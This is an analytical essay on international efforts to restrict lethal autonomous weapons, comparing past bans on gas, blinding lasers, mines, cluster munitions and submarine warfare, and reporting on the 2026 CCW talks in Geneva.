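The argument is a weaker justification for states than for suppliers. If a supplier refuses a contract, the same army may buy the same kind of weapon from another firm. But if North refuses to build a careless drone, South's drones don't replace North's. If each side's drones would carry out 50 wrongful strikes per 1,000 sorties, North's refusal prevents its own 50, whatever South does.

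The best reply is that losing the war could be much worse for civilians. Suppose a defeat would lead to 100,000 civilian deaths, and careless drones would make it one percentage point less likely. That would save 1,000 lives on average. If the drones made 50 wrongful strikes per 1,000 sorties, each killing one person, they would kill that many people in 20,000 sorties. Ukraine uses far more drones than that, though they could still save lives overall if they reduced the chance of defeat by enough.

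A less careful drone should also be compared with a careful one, rather than with no drone. In the earlier example, the threat from South would have to justify 50 wrongful strikes for the sake of 60 extra hits. The legal duty of distinction still applies when the enemy ignores it. If South's drones are the threat, North could counter them more directly with interceptors.

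## Why some weapons were banned and others kept

A treaty could assure North and South that neither will cut its safeguards first. States have tried to restrict other weapons by treaty for more than a century, with mixed results. The table compares five attempts.

| Weapon | Military usefulness | Substitutes | Signs of a violation | Timing of the ban | Major powers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
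| Poison gas | Moderate, less against troops with masks | Explosive shells | Symptoms, soil samples | 1899, before use, then 1925 and 1993 | Nearly all joined | Broken in 1915, mostly kept since |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Many | Eye injuries | 1995, before wide use | Joined | Kept |
| Anti-personnel mines | Moderate, mainly in defence | Partial | Mines in the ground | 1997, after long use | US, Russia and China stayed out | Five members left in 2025–26 |
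| Cluster munitions | High against scattered troops | Partial | Unexploded bomblets | 2008, after long use | US, Russia and China stayed out | One member left in 2025 |
| Unrestricted submarine warfare | Very high | Few for a weaker navy | Sunken merchant ships | 1930 and 1936, after heavy use | Joined | Collapsed in the Second World War |

Five cases are too few to separate the causes, and the ratings of usefulness are judgements. But the submarine rules failed even though all the main naval powers had accepted them, so a ban does not always hold when the major powers sign it.

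Two American law professors have tried to identify what else affects whether a weapon is banned or kept. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, Sean Watts (2015) looks at traits of the weapon, including how well it works, whether armies have already deployed it and how notorious it is. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers Is Poor Precedent for a Ban on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rebecca Crootof (2015) also considers whether other weapons can do the same job, whether the ban is narrow and clear, and whether anyone can identify violations.

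### Submarines and lasers

The submarine rules of the 1930s allowed submarines but required them to put a merchant ship's crew and passengers in a place of safety before sinking the ship. A captain who obeyed gave up most of what made the submarine useful, because it survived by hiding. On the surface, even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink it, and it had no room for the people it was supposed to rescue.

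Within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the United States ordered its submarines to attack Japanese shipping without restriction. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the commander of Germany's submarines had violated the rules of submarine warfare, but it did not base his sentence on this, partly because Britain and the United States had fought similarly.

A rule that a person must approve each drone attack could have the same weakness. The rule is easy to follow when a fibre-optic cable connects the pilot to the drone. But a drone attacking trucks 100 kilometres behind the front would need a working wireless link, and jamming may make maintaining that link as dangerous or difficult as surfacing was for a submarine.

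Blinding lasers were much easier to give up. In 1995, states agreed to ban lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs, even though these can damage eyes by accident, and soldiers could still use guns to stop an enemy. Campaigners often cite this ban as proof that states can prohibit a weapon before it spreads. Crootof objects that armies had little need for blinding lasers, whereas they already use autonomous weapons and find them valuable. That seems true of missile defence and increasingly true of drones.

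### The taboo on poison gas

Gas is a better precedent for a ban on something armies want. In 1899, delegates at The Hague banned shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Germany got around the wording in 1915 by releasing chlorine from cylinders, and both sides then used gas heavily, including in shells. Yet states renewed the ban on use in 1925, and the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War largely did not use gas in battle, even though Germany had nerve agents that its enemies didn't.

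The political scientist Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), argues that neither the cruelty of gas nor its military limits can explain why it was banned when other weapons were kept. By common estimates, gas killed about 7% of its roughly 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, and some officers defended it as more humane than high explosive. Price thinks the Hague ban mattered even though armies broke it, because it had marked gas as a separate kind of weapon that needed special justification. To win funding after the war, American supporters of gas advertised its power, which frightened the public. Armies also prepared less for gas warfare than they might have, which made them less able to start it.

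Fear of retaliation is a serious rival explanation. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, against opponents who couldn't retaliate with gas. Price connects such cases to the idea that "civilised" nations owed restraint mainly to one another, but fear of retaliation would produce the same pattern, and probably both mattered.

The history of gas also shows that a detected violation can go unpunished. UN investigators confirmed in the 1980s that Iraq was using gas against Iran, but Iraq suffered little for it because many governments didn't want Iran to win. In terms of the elimination condition, d was high and c was close to zero.

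If Price is right, an early ban on autonomous weapons could do some good even if armies later broke it. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International also urges states to act early, before these systems "become entrenched in military practice". Cordula Droege, the ICRC's director for international law, made the same point by comparing the problem to putting a genie back in its bottle, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026).

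### Mines and cluster munitions

Armies had used mines and cluster munitions for decades before the bans of 1997 and 2008. Governments that wanted to ban them got tired of talks in which any state could block a decision, so they negotiated both treaties outside those talks. They agreed on strong rules quickly, but the largest military powers did not join.

The mine treaty bans anti-personnel mines that explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. Such a mine is in effect a very crude autonomous weapon, because it attacks whoever steps on it. The treaty still allows a mine that a soldier sets off after seeing who is there, so it requires a human in the loop.

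Moral objections led to a treaty against cluster munitions, but the treaty left room for a more discriminating weapon that selects its own targets. Cluster munitions are indiscriminate because they scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many of the bombs do not explode until a civilian picks them up. The treaty exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms, can destroy and deactivate itself, and is designed to detect and attack a single target. Some artillery shells that meet these conditions release two submunitions, which search the ground for armoured vehicles.

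Stigma can also influence states that don't join a treaty. The United States never ratified the anti-personnel mine treaty, but over time it stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Even so, it began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in 2024.

### Leaving the mine treaty

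Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the mine treaty since 2025, the first members to do so. They cited the growing threat from Russia, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Poland's exit took effect last, in February 2026. In March 2025, Lithuania also became the first state to leave the cluster munition treaty, arguing that it needed every effective means to defend itself against Russia.

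Ukraine also wanted, in effect, to leave the mine treaty, but a state at war when its notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, citing Russia's extensive use of mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says the treaty doesn't permit suspension and that Ukraine has since produced and used new mines, including types delivered by drone. Canada, the UN and legal experts also reject the suspension, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

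Governments can bring back a banned weapon because they expect it to work, before anyone has shown that it does. Ukraine and the five states that left the mine ban treaty believe mines would help against a Russian invasion, but the public evidence is thin. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International says that during Poland's withdrawal, nobody presented data showing that anti-personnel mines had stopped Russian troops in Ukraine. Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* reports that military experts credit a whole series of defensive barriers instead. A campaigner told the same outlet that Finland has nevertheless announced plans to buy a million mines and to start making them in 2028.

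The mine ban treaty still has 162 members, including Norway, which borders Russia, and Lebanon, which joined while it was caught up in a conflict. But the five states that left are among those with the strongest military reasons to want mines, and the ban held easily in countries that didn't expect to need them. The number of remaining members therefore overstates how well the ban survives pressure.

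Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. About half the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so withdrawals from the treaty did not cause most of the harm. Any harm from Finland's or Poland's withdrawal would come later, if they lay mines.

The withdrawals are a bad sign for a ban on autonomous weapons. Ukraine and its neighbours face an enemy that makes drones without radio links attractive, and they may find autonomous drones more useful than mines. A treaty could make leaving harder by requiring several years' notice, but states that feared an invasion might then refuse to join.

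### Checking a setting in software

A treaty on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify than the earlier bans. A deminer can see what sets off a mine by examining it, but a drone's autonomy may be only a software setting, which an army could change after an inspector has left.

The wreckage also may not show whether the drone or its operator chose the target, since a drone can finish its attack in radio silence in either case. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia were able to read the drone's list of targets, but its maker could probably have prevented this by encrypting the list.

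A treaty might instead require an electronic record of the operator's approval for each attack. If an army skipped approval in 2% of its attacks, inspectors who checked 100 attacks at random would have an 87% chance of finding at least one violation. However, a drone without a communications link can't transmit a record during its final approach. Armies could also hide or forge the records, and few would hand them over during a war. Turkey told the UN expert group in September that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code or training data, according to a UN transcript.

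The group's definition is based on what a weapon can do. This would help inspectors a little, because they would only have to show that a weapon can find and attack targets on its own, not that anyone had used it that way. But the definition is broad, so states would also have to give up more weapons or accept limits on more of their arsenals.

### A ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC wants a narrower prohibition. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. The wording closely follows the mine treaty. The ban would cover a drone that searches a field for soldiers but not a gun that shoots down missiles.

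The ICRC argues that it is hard to imagine a realistic battle where autonomous weapons that target people would not seriously endanger civilians or wounded and surrendering soldiers. It also worries that police forces, criminals and terrorists would get them. For objects, it would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude a civilian bus, which is a lawful target while it carries troops but may no longer be carrying them when the drone arrives.

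This ban is more promising than a general one because it is clearer and lets armies keep using autonomy where it helps most and endangers civilians least. It would also prevent some of the faults that legal reviews struggle to catch. An officer could not lawfully set a drone to attack all men of fighting age, and nobody would need to argue about whether the software recognised surrender.

Armies would lose useful capabilities if autonomous drones could only target objects that are military by nature. Infantry is now often the main target at the front in Ukraine, and drones couldn't hunt soldiers on their own. Operators could still choose soldiers themselves and use terminal guidance or a cable to reach them, which is a fairly good substitute near the front but takes more labour. The limit would also stop drones from independently hunting civilian-type trucks that an army uses for supplies.

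An army could also evade a ban on targeting people by setting its drones to attack motorcycles, knowing that every motorcycle has a rider. The limit on objects would prevent this, which is a good reason to keep the two proposals together. Neither is in the text that the expert group adopted in September.

### New rules or existing law

Governments that oppose a treaty accept that autonomous weapons are subject to legal limits. At a meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that existing law applies fully and that it saw no convincing argument for more restrictions. It added that the weapons could reduce harm and that each state should decide how to keep humans in control. The American delegation wanted more time to work out how existing rules apply. The United States had argued earlier, in *Group of Governmental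 Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), that this technology can help forces obey the laws of war.

India warned against stigmatising new technology and said states face different security conditions. Singapore accepted that many people consider a binding treaty the gold standard, but argued that one without the states that make and use autonomous weapons would hardly be effective. According to The Week's *The United Nations aims to curb 'killer robots'*, the great powers also generally don't trust their competitors to follow the rules.

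Supporters of a treaty reply that general rules leave too much open. Austria fears that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" would undermine the law, and New Zealand wants common obligations and standards. This fear seems reasonable because the American and British phrases about human judgement are flexible. A treaty could turn those phrases into a minimum standard that a minister can't lower by changing policy.

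States disagree mainly over how much existing law requires. If it already forbids weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, writing this down should place no new burden on law-abiding states. Yet Brazil complained that the final September text failed to recognise that prohibition. The text also no longer mentioned predictability, reliability or traceability. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. They could answer that detailed wording creates new duties while appearing to restate old ones, and Turkey put on record that it accepted no new duties. But anyone who relies on existing law to protect civilians should want its requirements to be specific enough for engineers to follow and testers to check.

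The argument that good autonomous weapons could save civilians is strongest against a total ban, but most treaty supporters favour prohibiting only some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. That approach could allow a drone that spares civilians better than a pilot does, unless it was built to target people.

### The November 2026 conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which states banned blinding lasers, has 128 members, who make decisions by consensus. In October 2026, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China was among nine states that abstained. CCW members met in Geneva from November 16 for the review conference they hold every five years.

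Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement and aiming to finish within a year. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement. According to The Straits Times, Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the participation of observers such as the European Union and campaign groups. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own drones.

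About 100 states supported binding rules, but reports differ on where some important states stand. WGCU lists France and Germany among those seeking a strict timetable, while Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing *The Guardian*, lists both as opponents of a new binding law. France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate but would work towards any mandate that everyone could support, so each report may be describing part of France's position.

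The talks ended on November 21 with states agreeing to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. They used that word because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". The expert group is to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The new mandate is firmer than the one from 2021. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots military powers stymie ban* (2021) reports that the earlier mandate asked states to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" during ten days of meetings. But Russia or the United States can still block any text in 2028, and by then armies will have had two more years to add the drones to their forces.

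Treaty supporters could leave the consensus process, as they did for mines and cluster munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munition treaty, thinks states could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons in 15 months. Diplomats warned in 2021 that a ban would be of little use if only states that don't make the weapons joined, according to *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (News, 2021).

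That warning is too pessimistic about stigma, since the United States greatly changed its practice on mines without signing the mine treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons might also discourage banks, component suppliers and smaller armies from funding, supplying or using them. However, Russia stayed out of the mine treaty and laid mines in Ukraine on a scale not seen for decades. This helped persuade its neighbours to leave the treaty. If Russia also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, those neighbours would have the same reason not to join.
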